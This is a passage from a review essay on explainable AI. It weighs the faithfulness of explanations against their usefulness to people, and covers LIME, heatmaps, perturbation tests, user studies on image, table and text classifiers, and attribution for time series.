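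Another approach makes faithfulness easier to measure by hiding parts of the inputs during training, so that the model learns to handle incomplete ones. The inputs in a perturbation test are then no longer unfamiliar to the model, and a computer can search for the explanation that scores best. Unlike ROAR, this approach tests the same model that people use.

This removes one defect of perturbation tests but leaves others. If deleted readings are replaced with 1, a search for the smallest set of readings whose deletion clears the fault detector's flag would still choose explanation B, which describes the computation incorrectly. Researchers who optimise explanations for a test build any error in the test into the explanations.

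Another proposal is to train models to explain themselves in words. Madsen and colleagues consider this dangerous without solid evidence that the explanations are faithful. For all these approaches, they ask researchers to start with a specific, measurable definition of faithfulness. They treat how well people understand the explanations as a separate question and do not address it.

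## The argument for judging explanations by what people understand

Even defenders of faithfulness admit that a complete record of a network's computation would explain nothing to a human reader. The rival argument starts from this point. People give explanations to other people for a purpose, so an explanation succeeds if the recipient comes to understand what they need to, or can act well. A simplification that departs from the model may achieve this better than a complete account. On this view, the final test is what people can do after receiving the explanation, and faithfulness is at most a means to that end. Most of the philosophers who defend the premises attach conditions to this conclusion.

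### Answers to somebody's question

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and found that people rarely want the complete cause of an event. They ask why one thing happened rather than another (the foil), and one or two causes usually satisfy them. Most adults can explain to a child why a ball stops bouncing without tracing every earlier cause. A good explainer also takes into account what the listener already believes.

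Miller illustrates this with an imaginary classifier of arthropods, such as spiders and insects. If a person asks why it labelled an image a spider rather than a beetle, the answer is that the animal has eight legs while beetles have six. Spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings, but one difference is enough. If the person asks why the label was not "octopus", the leg count doesn't help, because an octopus also has eight limbs. The answer is instead that the system classifies only arthropods.

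The choice of foil also matters for the fault detector, which flags the series 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 because it jumps. The flagged machine differs from one that stays at 5 only in jumping, but it differs from one that stays at 1 in both jumping and running high. If a heatmap doesn't name a foil, viewers may compare the machine with one that stays at 1 and wrongly conclude that it was flagged for running high.

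This argument does not justify false explanations. "It has eight legs" is a partial answer, but it is true if the classifier counted legs, and Miller agrees that truth matters. The survey's findings count against letting experts decide what is helpful, because the people who know a model best are badly placed to judge what a lay user needs. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) therefore calls for tests with the intended users in their actual work. As recently as 2026, *Explanations as Dialogues* argued against the assumption that technical fidelity is enough.

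### Understanding as an ability

In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) turn this social view into a definition of explanation as an act of communication that gives an audience some relevant understanding. They link understanding to the ability to draw inferences. Someone who can't work out that a computer stopped because its hard disk broke doesn't understand computers, even if they have memorized a textbook on them.

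The inferences needed to understand something depend on the purpose. A man may say he understands his fridge because he can keep food fresh in it, then say he doesn't when he has to repair it. So Nyrup and Robinson call a model explainable only relative to a context. For the model to be explainable, someone must be able to give a particular audience the information it needs to draw the inferences the purpose requires.

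Their example of a traffic predictor shows how a simple and accurate explanation can still fail. It predicts congestion at a junction whenever certain pixels in the city's camera images are active. If those pixels are scattered over several cameras, a traffic engineer can't make sense of the rule. If they show the turn-off onto a road that leads to the junction, the engineer can see why the rule works and whether roadworks might break it. If they show a car park across town, the engineer knows which place the predictor uses but not why it matters. The rule is equally faithful and short in all three cases.

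Sometimes the useful information is about the model as a whole rather than a particular decision. Nyrup and Robinson cite Sendak and colleagues, who built a tool for detecting sepsis. The clinicians wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions they had designed it for. They were not interested in what had caused a patient's sepsis, since the treatment was the same regardless.

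Judging explanations by their effect on people risks mistaking persuasion for understanding. Pragmatists reply that understanding takes more than feeling enlightened. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) holds that a person understands why a model made a decision if they accept an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns, and they can use that information. Persuasion produces only the acceptance. Nyrup and Robinson compare manipulative explanations to lies, which work only because people generally assume that assertions aim at the truth.

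But a false story can also give people an ability they want. Nyrup and Robinson themselves raise an awkward case, in which a model predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma and the relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. If the only purpose is to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, an astrological story counts as a good explanation under the definition. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but add that coherence is rarely the only purpose and that offering relatives nothing else would be paternalistic and perhaps manipulative. Still, they want to allow for the view that a dying patient may need a meaningful story more than an accurate one.

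Nyrup and Robinson's reply moves the dispute from the explanation to the choice of its purpose. They consider this an advantage, because people can then argue openly about ethics instead of about the word "explanation". That openness is hard to guarantee, since relatives who receive the astrological account can't object to its purpose unless they find out that somebody else chose it.

### What the ideal gas law gets wrong

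Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues for tolerating some falsehood in explanations. Traditional theories of scientific explanation require an explanation to be true, which Páez thinks is impossible for the decisions of opaque networks. Yet people learn a lot from representations that are not strictly true. A subway map, for example, distorts the distances between stations to make the network easy to follow, although it must still show the right lines, stations and intersections.

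Fleisher uses the same idea against what he calls the rationalization objection, which critics such as Rudin raise against LIME and similar methods. The small linear model that LIME fits computes a different function from the classifier, and its predictions sometimes differ from the classifier's. Critics infer that the linear model can't help anyone understand the classifier much. Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the inference, because scientific models often have the same defects and still help people understand. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, responds similarly to Rudin's claim that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", arguing that science has not historically demanded strict fidelity to the truth.

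Philosophers often use the ideal gas law as an example:

$$PV = nRT$$

It relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$, amount $n$ and temperature $T$ of a gas through a constant $R$. The law treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up negligible space and don't attract one another. No such molecules exist. The van der Waals equation makes a correction for each error:

$$\left(P + \frac{a n^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

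Here $a$ measures the attraction between molecules and $b$ the space they occupy. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 24.6 litres, both equations give a pressure of about 1 atmosphere. In a hundredth of that volume, the ideal gas law gives about 100 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation about 62. A chemist knows in advance that the ideal gas law is a good guide at the larger volume and a poor one at the smaller.

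Fleisher argues that such distortions have three benefits and that LIME offers all of them. The most obvious is simplicity. Distortions can also show what doesn't matter. Setting molecular attraction to zero shows a chemist that attraction makes no important difference in that case, and LIME greys out the parts of a photograph that made no important difference to the label. Finally, distortions can isolate one pattern among many. For example, a model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect evolution, but leaving them out reveals the long-term advantage of sharing. LIME similarly ignores large changes to the input, because someone who was refused a loan, for example, is more likely to be able to make small changes.

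A bad model can be simple too, so Fleisher counts these benefits as evidence only if the model also predicts well. The comparison with the gas law holds only if the user of an explanation is in roughly the chemist's position. The explanation has to be accurate about the relation the user is interested in, and the user has to know where it stops being accurate.

A simplified rule for the fault detector can meet both conditions. Suppose every machine in a factory starts at 1 and changes its level at most once. Then the rule "a reading above 4 sets off the flag" is always right, even though the detector flags rises of more than 3. An operator can safely use the rule if they know it only holds for machines like these. Otherwise, they will wrongly expect no flag when a machine jumps from 0 to 3.5.

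LIME users often lack this knowledge. According to Fleisher, LIME warns them when it can't find a reasonably faithful linear model, but a partly greyed-out photograph doesn't show how far from the original input the linear model can be trusted. Páez therefore requires simplified models to be as faithful as possible, with their limitations fully disclosed. Páez is also less satisfied with LIME than Fleisher is. Páez thinks that changing inputs and watching the outputs yields only weakly supported generalisations, and that people who want to know why a model made a decision need some grasp of how it works.

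The kind of error also matters. Páez discusses an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which someone blames vandals for a house fire that faulty wiring caused, and so doesn't understand why the house burned down. Páez responds with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to explain why a bridge collapsed. Newtonian physics is strictly false, but the engineer still understands the collapse, because the explanation identifies the right causes and gets the quantities only very slightly wrong. The person who blames vandals has the wrong cause. An explanation of a classifier can contain either kind of error, and the comparison with science is a reason to accept only the engineer's kind.

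Another doubt is whether anyone can tell a sound explanation from a merely plausible one when nobody fully understands the original network. Fleisher replies that scientists face the same problem. They understand the climate only through models, and they trust the models that predict well. People who study classifiers have one advantage over climate scientists, since they can run the classifier on any input. However, LIME fits a new model to every decision, whereas chemists have tested a single gas law on many gases, so LIME's past successes don't guarantee that its latest model is sound. Fleisher concedes that many current explanations may be poorly supported, given how often LIME and SHAP disagree, but he claims that nothing rules out success in principle.

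### Whether faithfulness is only a means

The comparison with science justifies explanations that are accurate about what matters, even if they are inaccurate elsewhere. This is a weaker conclusion than the one the argument began with. The gas law is useful because the relation it gives between pressure and volume is very nearly true of a thin gas. The comparison therefore doesn't justify indifference to accuracy, and Fleisher himself requires a LIME model to agree closely with the classifier near the input in question.

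Fleisher also argues that people are entitled to the true reasons for decisions about them. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was too low, low income should be the real reason. Suppose the model relied on the applicant's postcode instead, and the applicant then finds a better-paid job, moves to a richer district and gets the loan. The false explanation led to a good result, but it kept the applicant from objecting to the use of postcodes.

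A pragmatist could answer that one purpose of the explanation was to enable the applicant to object. Nyrup and Robinson's definition allows for this, since the inferences that the applicant needs would then include the true reason for the refusal. But user studies still couldn't replace faithfulness tests, because an evaluator can't tell whether the applicant has inferred the true reason without examining the model.

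### How people read an accurate explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg added the condition of alignment to faithfulness because an accurate explanation can still mislead. They draw on a distinction from social science between causal attribution, which identifies the causes of behaviour, and social attribution, which ascribes intentions to whoever or whatever behaved. People readily ascribe intentions to machines. For example, a user who notices that a translation system always makes doctors male may conclude that it "believes" all doctors are men. An aligned explanation has to fit the intentions that people will ascribe to the model.

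Jacovi and Goldberg invent a film review to show what can go wrong. The reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. This classifier also has a selector that passes chosen words to a predictor. The selector has learned to imitate the words that people highlight, and also that "Iran" tends to occur in negative reviews. It reaches a negative verdict because of "Iran" but sends the predictor "disappointed", a reason people find more acceptable. The highlight accurately shows the only word the predictor received, but the verdict would have been positive if the film had been about Hawaii.

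Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the pursuit of plausibility is an ethical issue. People sometimes explain a decision to justify it or to persuade someone of it, but the user of a classifier wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is right. If developers train a model to give plausible explanations, its wrong decisions will come with convincing excuses. Jacovi and Goldberg compare the difference between a wrong decision alone and one with a convincing excuse to the difference between an innocent mistake and an intentional lie. Pragmatists can agree, since Nyrup and Robinson also treat manipulation as a misuse of explanation.

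To fix this, Jacovi and Goldberg reorder the steps. The predictor first classifies the whole text. The selector then chooses some words, and the system checks that the predictor makes the same decision from those words alone. A user can now correctly read the highlight as evidence for the decision, though not as a summary of everything that influenced it. The highlight still might not reveal the role of "Iran", because "disappointed" might pass the check too.

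They also let users ask why the model didn't choose another class, called the foil. The user names the foil and highlights words that seem to support it. If the model assigns those words alone to the foil, a search finds the fewest extra words that restore the original decision. In one test of an automatic version, a classifier had labelled a business story about faulty Siemens phones as science and technology. Without the headline, it labelled the story correctly, but adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" restored the mistake.

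### Positions in between

Many researchers want explanations to be both faithful and useful to people, but disagree about how to combine the two. Rizzo and colleagues, who regard an explanation as evidence from the model together with a human interpretation of it, put faithfulness ahead of usefulness. They want faithfulness built into explanation methods, especially in biomedicine, and call plausibility important but not indispensable.

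*Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical imaging from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, uses another order: consistency, plausibility, fidelity and then usefulness. Evaluators who check plausibility before fidelity may discard an accurate heatmap, such as one that marks the word "portable" in an X-ray image, because it looks wrong.

Another approach lets the standard vary with the purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish between disputing a decision, debugging a model and taking its advice, and Nyrup and Robinson consider scientific research. Different simplifications are acceptable for each purpose.

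| Purpose | What the person needs to know | What the explanation can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a classifier | Whether it used the wrong part of the input or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part | Parts of the computation that had no role in the error |
| Contesting a decision | Which factors drove the decision | The arithmetic that combined them |
| Getting a different result | Which feasible change would alter the decision | Factors the person can't change |
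| Learning about the subject | How the model's patterns relate to existing knowledge | Quirks of the particular model |

Nyrup and Robinson apply their definition to a model by Song and colleagues that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness within a year. The model was right 88% of the time on data outside its training set. Doctors had scored eight patients who later regained consciousness below the legal threshold for withdrawing life support, and the model correctly predicted recovery for seven of them. Song and colleagues call the model interpretable because it is a linear function of nine features, many of which describe activity in known brain areas or the connections between them. Nyrup and Robinson agree that it is highly explainable to neuroscientists, who can compare it with earlier studies. They treat its explainability to doctors separately, because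 doctors need to draw other inferences when deciding whether to adopt the model or what its prediction means for one patient.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, likewise reject a single standard for all of medicine. A simple explanation is convenient but may hide complexity and mislead, while a complex one is less convenient but less likely to do so. They compare this to the conflict between cutting healthcare costs and keeping people alive, where nobody would abandon either aim. The right balance depends on the case. Software that speeds up image reconstruction may need no explanation, but a tool that predicts complications may need one if doctors have to evaluate the reasons for a predicted risk.

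The type of data also matters. Cinà and colleagues point out that when a heatmap marks a kidney in a scan, the doctor can't tell whether the network recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. An entry in a health record, such as a glucose level, has a clear meaning, so a doctor can consider whether it was a sensible basis for the prediction. That only works if the model used the glucose level, so the explanation must still be faithful to be useful. Doctors can also read too much into a faithful score. A high score for glucose, for example, doesn't show that lowering the patient's glucose would lower the risk. *Explainable AI in healthcare* observes that many users want causal explanations, which these methods often can't provide, and recommends using the methods as descriptive tools.

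Critics of explainable AI in medicine also worry that doctors will misuse explanations, for example by believing those that confirm what they already think. Cinà and colleagues recommend training, just as only specialists may operate X-ray machines because the operator has to know how the machine can fail. They also note that researchers often misuse p-values, and that this is no reason to abandon significance testing. Training is a reasonable answer for doctors who use the same tool every day, but it doesn't help a patient or a loan applicant who receives a single explanation. That explanation would have to come with a plain statement of its limits.

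## What user studies have found with images, tables and text

Experiments can test whether an explanation helps people understand a model, but researchers seldom run them. According to Baer and colleagues, most computer scientists evaluate explanations by computation alone, partly because user studies are slow and costly. Cost can't be the whole reason, since *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports testing one method in one scenario for only about $50. The existing experiments give little support to developers who rely on computed scores and assume that a better score means a more helpful explanation. However, several of these experiments are weaker evidence against faithfulness than they first appear.

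### Predicting what a model will do

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiments, four in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first, some participants had a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used eight. Some in each group also saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while the rest saw only its predictions. All of these participants saw the same apartments and predicted prices.

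People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. People who saw the weights of the eight-feature model were the worst, behind even those who saw no weights, although a linear model's weights are a complete and perfectly faithful explanation of it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but a second experiment with 750 new participants gave the same result. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) similarly found that their 1,000 participants became less accurate at working out a model's output as the number of operations increased.

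Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation with 32 students and two classifiers. One classifier labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Besides LIME and prototypes, they tested Anchor (which states conditions under which the prediction will very probably stay the same), a series of small edits that leads to a different prediction, and a combination of all four. The table gives the change in the students' accuracy at predicting the classifier's output, in percentage points, with the 95% margin of error.

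| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (±9.6) | +11.3 (±8.8) |
| Anchor | +1.7 (±9.4) | +5.0 (±8.6) |
| Prototypes | +3.7 (±9.7) | +1.7 (±10.1) |
| Series of edits | −1.9 (±13.3) | +5.3 (±10.1) |
| Combination | +3.8 (±11.1) | +0.3 (±10.3) |

Only LIME on income records produced a clear gain. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, prototypes raised accuracy by 9.5 points in the tests where students predicted the model's response to an edited input. Neither gain is secure, because each grouping contains ten comparisons. Even if no explanation worked, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent comparisons looked significant. The null results are just as uncertain. LIME's effect on film reviews could be anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 11, so the experiment did not rule out a large benefit.

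One of the failures suggests that the explanations gave students too little information about how edits would change a label. The classifier had labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Students had to predict its label after three words changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary" and "human" to "devoid". The label became negative, and only 7 of 13 answers were right. Anchor had given "bittersweet" as the condition for the positive label, which didn't help students predict the label of a sentence without that word. LIME had given five words weights of less than 0.04 each, against a starting value of 0.91, so no edit looked large enough to change the label.

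Colin and colleagues ran a larger experiment on images, with 1,150 participants and six attribution methods. Participants studied 15 images in three rounds, together with the classifier's decisions and, in most groups, one kind of heatmap. After each round, they predicted the classifier's decisions on seven new images without heatmaps.

The results depended on the classifier. One classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background. In the last round, people who had seen Grad-CAM's heatmaps predicted 84% of its decisions, compared with 63% for people who had seen no heatmaps. Another classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that lay people find hard to tell apart. Accuracy was 79% without heatmaps and between 82% and 86% with the three most helpful methods. The third classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the methods helped people predict it.

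The best method differed between classifiers. Plain gradients were among the least useful methods for the classifier of huskies and wolves but among the most useful for the classifier of leaves.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed on the foxes because a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. A viewer recognises snow when a heatmap marks the snow behind a husky, but when it marks a fox's ear, the viewer can't tell whether the ear's shape, size or colour mattered. In support, they found that heatmaps helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked alike. That pattern depends heavily on the foxes, the only one of the three datasets where every method failed, so other differences between the datasets could also explain it. But it fits an earlier finding by Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional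 Neural Networks*, that heatmaps helped people learn some of the features a network was sensitive to but helped them very little to predict its output for new images.

### Whether faithfulness scores forecast human performance

Colin and colleagues also compared each method's usefulness to people with its score on the deletion test. They found no clear link, though methods with better scores tended to help people slightly less. On the two datasets where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among those with the best deletion scores. They warn that too much emphasis on faithfulness may make explanations less useful. A more cautious reading is that too much emphasis on the deletion test may have this effect, since changing the replacement value can reverse which of two explanations scores higher.

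In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025), Kares, Speith and colleagues showed each of 166 graduates in information technology heatmaps from one of three methods, all explaining the same image network. One method was guided backpropagation, which lets only positive gradients through and produces pictures resembling outlines. For each of 12 classes, participants saw three heatmaps, estimated how often the network was right about that class, and predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly. Afterwards they rated their trust and satisfaction.

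| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimating the network's accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The ratings were similar across the methods. Grad-CAM led to the most accurate estimates, but only by two or three points. In every group, participants' predictions for single images were little better than chance. Guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven computed scores, including two of the three that measure faithfulness.

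Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may therefore suit audits and other uses where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. That would be a risky choice, because guided backpropagation clearly fails the test of scrambling a network's weights. Its output hardly depends on what the network has learned, so it can't be the most faithful of the three methods in any useful sense. The experiment is better evidence that the computed scores measure faithfulness poorly than that faithful explanations are unhelpful.

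The way the heatmaps were presented may also explain the result. Participants could see the photograph clearly behind Grad-CAM's heatmap, only faintly behind LIME's, and not at all behind guided backpropagation's. Kares and colleagues tried to compensate by placing the original photograph above each heatmap, but Grad-CAM's users still had less work matching the two.

Baer and colleagues object more broadly to experiments of this type. Attribution methods differ in appearance, sparsity and complexity as well as in faithfulness, so a comparison between methods can't show which of these caused a difference in results. Their faithfulness scores also often differ only slightly, perhaps too little to have a visible effect on people. A better design would vary only faithfulness, as Baer and colleagues later did with time series.

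They also cite *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) as evidence that computed scores do not predict human performance. In that experiment, 320 lay people decided whether an image classifier's label was right. They saw the label and the classifier's confidence in it, and most also saw a heatmap or three similar images from the training data. Nguyen and colleagues correlated the participants' accuracy with three common heatmap scores, for two attribution methods and two sets of photographs. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22, where 0 means no relationship.

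But those scores measure how well a heatmap matches a box that a person drew around the object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The result is therefore evidence against choosing heatmaps by their agreement with people, at least for this task, but it doesn't show whether faithful heatmaps are useful.

Participants could also do the task from the photograph alone, since anyone who knows what a lorikeet looks like can reject the label "lorikeet" for another bird. As a control, Nguyen and colleagues included heatmaps from a program that marks the most conspicuous object in a picture without using the classifier. On photographs of many kinds of objects, some altered to make the classifier mislabel them, people were right 72.1% of the time with these heatmaps and 72.6% of the time with Grad-CAM's.

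Colin and colleagues used a similar control, but it did not help people. After studying heatmaps made without using the husky classifier, people correctly predicted 61% of its decisions in the last round, slightly fewer than people who had seen no heatmaps and far fewer than the 84% for Grad-CAM. People need to know about the classifier to predict its decisions, but judging whether a bird is labelled correctly requires knowledge of birds. A heatmap unconnected to the model can help with that judgement, so success at it is little evidence that people have understood the model.

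### What wrong explanations do

Other researchers have deliberately shown people incorrect explanations. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people, most of them experienced birders, to identify 12 birds from photographs. Participants gave an answer, saw a classifier's answer with an explanation, and then answered again. The classifier identified six birds correctly and six incorrectly, and in each group three explanations were correct and three were incorrect. The explanation was a sentence describing the bird for some participants, and the three training images that the system rated most similar for others.

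Correct explanations made people, especially non-experts, more likely to replace a wrong answer with the classifier's right one. Baer and colleagues conclude that, overall, incorrect explanations reduced accuracy, particularly among non-experts. Experts could rely on their own knowledge. Among people who received sentences, for example, experts were better than non-experts at keeping a right answer when the classifier offered a wrong one.

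Morrison and colleagues counted a sentence as incorrect if it contradicted a field guide's description of the species the classifier had named, and a set of images as incorrect if at least two showed a different species. They did not test whether either kind of explanation was faithful to the classifier's reasoning. In one case, the classifier labelled a Tennessee warbler as an orange-crowned warbler, but all three similar images showed Tennessee warblers. This explanation counted as incorrect even though it correctly showed which images had the most similar features and could have alerted a birder to the mistake.

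Two further experiments found similar harm. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) gave 160 participants written explanations of architectural styles. Baer and colleagues report that incorrect explanations made people less accurate both when they worked with the AI and when they later worked alone. The later loss suggests that people had learned something false about architecture, as well as accepting bad advice. Baer and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a study by Cabitza and colleagues, who gave people logic puzzles with inconsistent explanations.

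All three experiments support the claim that a false explanation can cause harm. But their explanations were false about birds, buildings and puzzles, while the argument for faithfulness concerns explanations that are false about the model. The experiments also measured how well people did the task with the AI's help. A drop in accuracy may mean that people misunderstood the classifier, or only that they relied on it at the wrong times.

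### Reliance on wrong advice

An explanation can improve the average decision just by making people accept more advice, if the advice is usually good. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (a different Bansal from Hase's co-author) in which explanations improved the joint performance of people and an AI on language tasks. The explanations did so by making people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong.

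Nguyen and colleagues saw the same tendency with most of their explanations. Its effect depended on whether people could judge the answer for themselves. On ordinary photographs of everyday things, a system that automatically accepted the classifier's more confident labels made the right choice 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence scores were right 84.8% of the time, or 88.8% with the best heatmap. On photographs of dog breeds, people with confidence scores did worse than the automatic system, with or without heatmaps. A heatmap that covers most of a dog's body looks reasonable for almost any breed, and when Nguyen and colleagues altered the dog photographs to fool the classifier, explanations tended to make people agree with its mistakes.

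The three similar training images did better than heatmaps on everyday objects and unaltered dogs, but not on altered dogs. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies of heatmaps, also reports that other kinds of explanation usually outperformed them. A plain statement of the AI's confidence outperformed heatmaps in most comparisons too.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can make people less critical. In their experiments on apartment prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not adjust for the lack of bedrooms. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though the bathroom weight was on their screen.

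This probably happened because the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. The effect appeared in three of the four experiments, but not in the one where people estimated every price before seeing the model and so had already looked at each flat. In the last experiment, some participants also received a warning that the flat was unusual. They corrected the price more, and showing the weights no longer made a significant difference. The problem was therefore partly one of presentation, and a designer could reduce it without making the explanation less faithful.

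In these experiments, people who understood a model better did not necessarily rely on it more. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at predicting its estimates, but on ordinary flats they followed its advice no more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature model. They would have made better estimates if they had copied the model.

Explanations may also fail to change reliance at all. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared people who worked alone, people who saw an AI's prediction, and people who saw a prediction with an explanation. Predictions tended to improve decisions, but the study found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved them further or helped people notice when the AI was wrong. Baer and colleagues cite other studies in which explanations did reduce excessive reliance.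 The effect seems to depend on the task, the explanation and how easily people can check the answer.

### Feeling informed

Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students could tell which explanations had helped them. The students rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had made its prediction. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in the student's accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for income records was almost the same. These ranges include zero but don't rule out a modest relationship. The combined explanation was among the highest rated for both classifiers, but it produced no clear improvement in accuracy for either.

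Confidence is not a reliable sign either. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a classifier. They were right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. In the first apartment experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the two-feature model with visible weights than in the opaque eight-feature one, but they did not follow it more closely. The difference in confidence was no longer significant in the second experiment.

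Researchers still ask users for their opinions of explanations. In the user study for *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave them enough information to understand a model's decision and whether they trusted its classification. They also chose the heatmap they found easiest to understand. Their answers can show which heatmaps they prefer, but not whether they learned anything about the model from them.

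## Why the two criteria come apart in time series

In most of the experiments with photographs, tables and film reviews, participants could recognise what an explanation marked, such as snow, a person's age or the word "bittersweet". In a time series, an explanation marks a stretch of curve, which may mean nothing to the viewer even if the classifier relied on it. The fault detector discussed earlier is a time-series classifier, and it illustrates one way the two criteria can conflict. Longer series and trained networks introduce other ways, some of which also interfere with tests of faithfulness.

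### Patterns at no single moment

A heatmap over time shows where something happened, but some classes don't differ at any particular time. Suppose a classifier sorts engine recordings by the length of a repeating cycle, which lasts 10 readings in one class and 16 in the other. A recording of 80 readings contains eight short cycles or five long ones. No single reading reveals the cycle length, and if a few readings are hidden, the rest are still enough to work it out. A faithful heatmap is therefore about equally bright from start to finish, and viewers learn almost nothing from it. A frequency chart could show the reason for the classification with one marked bar, at eight cycles per recording or at five.

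Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, show how to obtain such a chart for a classifier trained on ordinary series. They need a conversion $F$ that loses no information, such as the Fourier transform, which turns a series into its frequencies. If $M$ is the classifier and $z = F(x)$ is the converted series, they define

$$M'(z) = M\bigl(F^{-1}(z)\bigr)$$

The new classifier $M'$ takes frequencies, turns them back into a series and passes the series to $M$. It makes the same decisions as $M$, but an attribution method applied to it scores frequencies instead of readings.

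One of their tests used FordA, a public collection of engine-noise recordings in two classes. They applied DeepLIFT, which compares a network's response to an input with its response to a reference input. They then set every reading or frequency with a non-negligible score to zero and counted how often the predicted class changed. It changed for 52% of recordings when DeepLIFT scored readings and for 97% when it scored frequencies. Even the 52% is unimpressive, because a network that put every blanked recording in the same class would change about half the labels if the classes were equally common. The frequency explanations were also sparser, scoring 0.92 against 0.58 on a scale where 1 means a single part has all the importance.

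Changing the form of the explanation improved both its faithfulness score and its sparsity. The result shows that the network's output depends on certain frequencies, but not that the network calculates them. Rezaei and Liu also assume, without testing it with people, that sparser explanations are easier to interpret. A mechanic who has never seen a frequency chart might find the curve easier to interpret. The best form is also hard to guess. For recordings of hand movements, they expected the changes between neighbouring readings to give the sparsest explanation, but frequencies gave a sparser one.

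Those changes suit the fault detector. The series 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 becomes 1, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, where the first number is the starting level and the others are changes. An explanation can mark the 4 alone, which shows the viewer that the jump mattered, whereas explanation A could only mark the readings on either side of it. Setting the 4 to zero and converting the series back gives 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, which resets exactly the three readings that explanation B marks. Much of the conflict between A and B arose because both had to describe a change by marking levels.

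### Gaps that look like events

A deletion test needs a replacement value that represents the absence of a signal, and many time series have no such value. Researchers usually rescale each series so that its average is zero. As Rezaei and Liu point out, zero then means an average level rather than an absence. In a record of electricity use, a switched-off appliance falls below zero after rescaling. In a heart recording, rest appears as a nearly constant line, which may be at any level. Writing zeros into such a series can create steps and spikes that a network may respond to. On one set of heartbeats, zeroing the readings that DeepLIFT marked changed the predicted class in only 4% of cases. When DeepLIFT instead scored changes between readings, where zero means no change, zeroing the marked changes altered the class in every case.

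A replacement value can also be typical of one of the classes. A healthy machine produces a flat series for the fault detector, so replacing its readings with their average has no effect. Every explanation of a "no fault" decision on such a series gets a degradation score of 0, however good or bad it is.

Trained networks show a similar imbalance. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested five attribution methods on two networks and four public datasets. They replaced up to half of each series with values such as zeros, random noise or local averages. On FordB, another set of engine recordings, the three better methods had clearly positive degradation scores for one class, but scores for the other clustered around zero.

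To expose such gaps, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average score. For two classes, the adjusted score is

$$\mathrm{DS}_c = \overline{\mathrm{DS}} - \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\bigl|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1 - \overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0\bigr|$$

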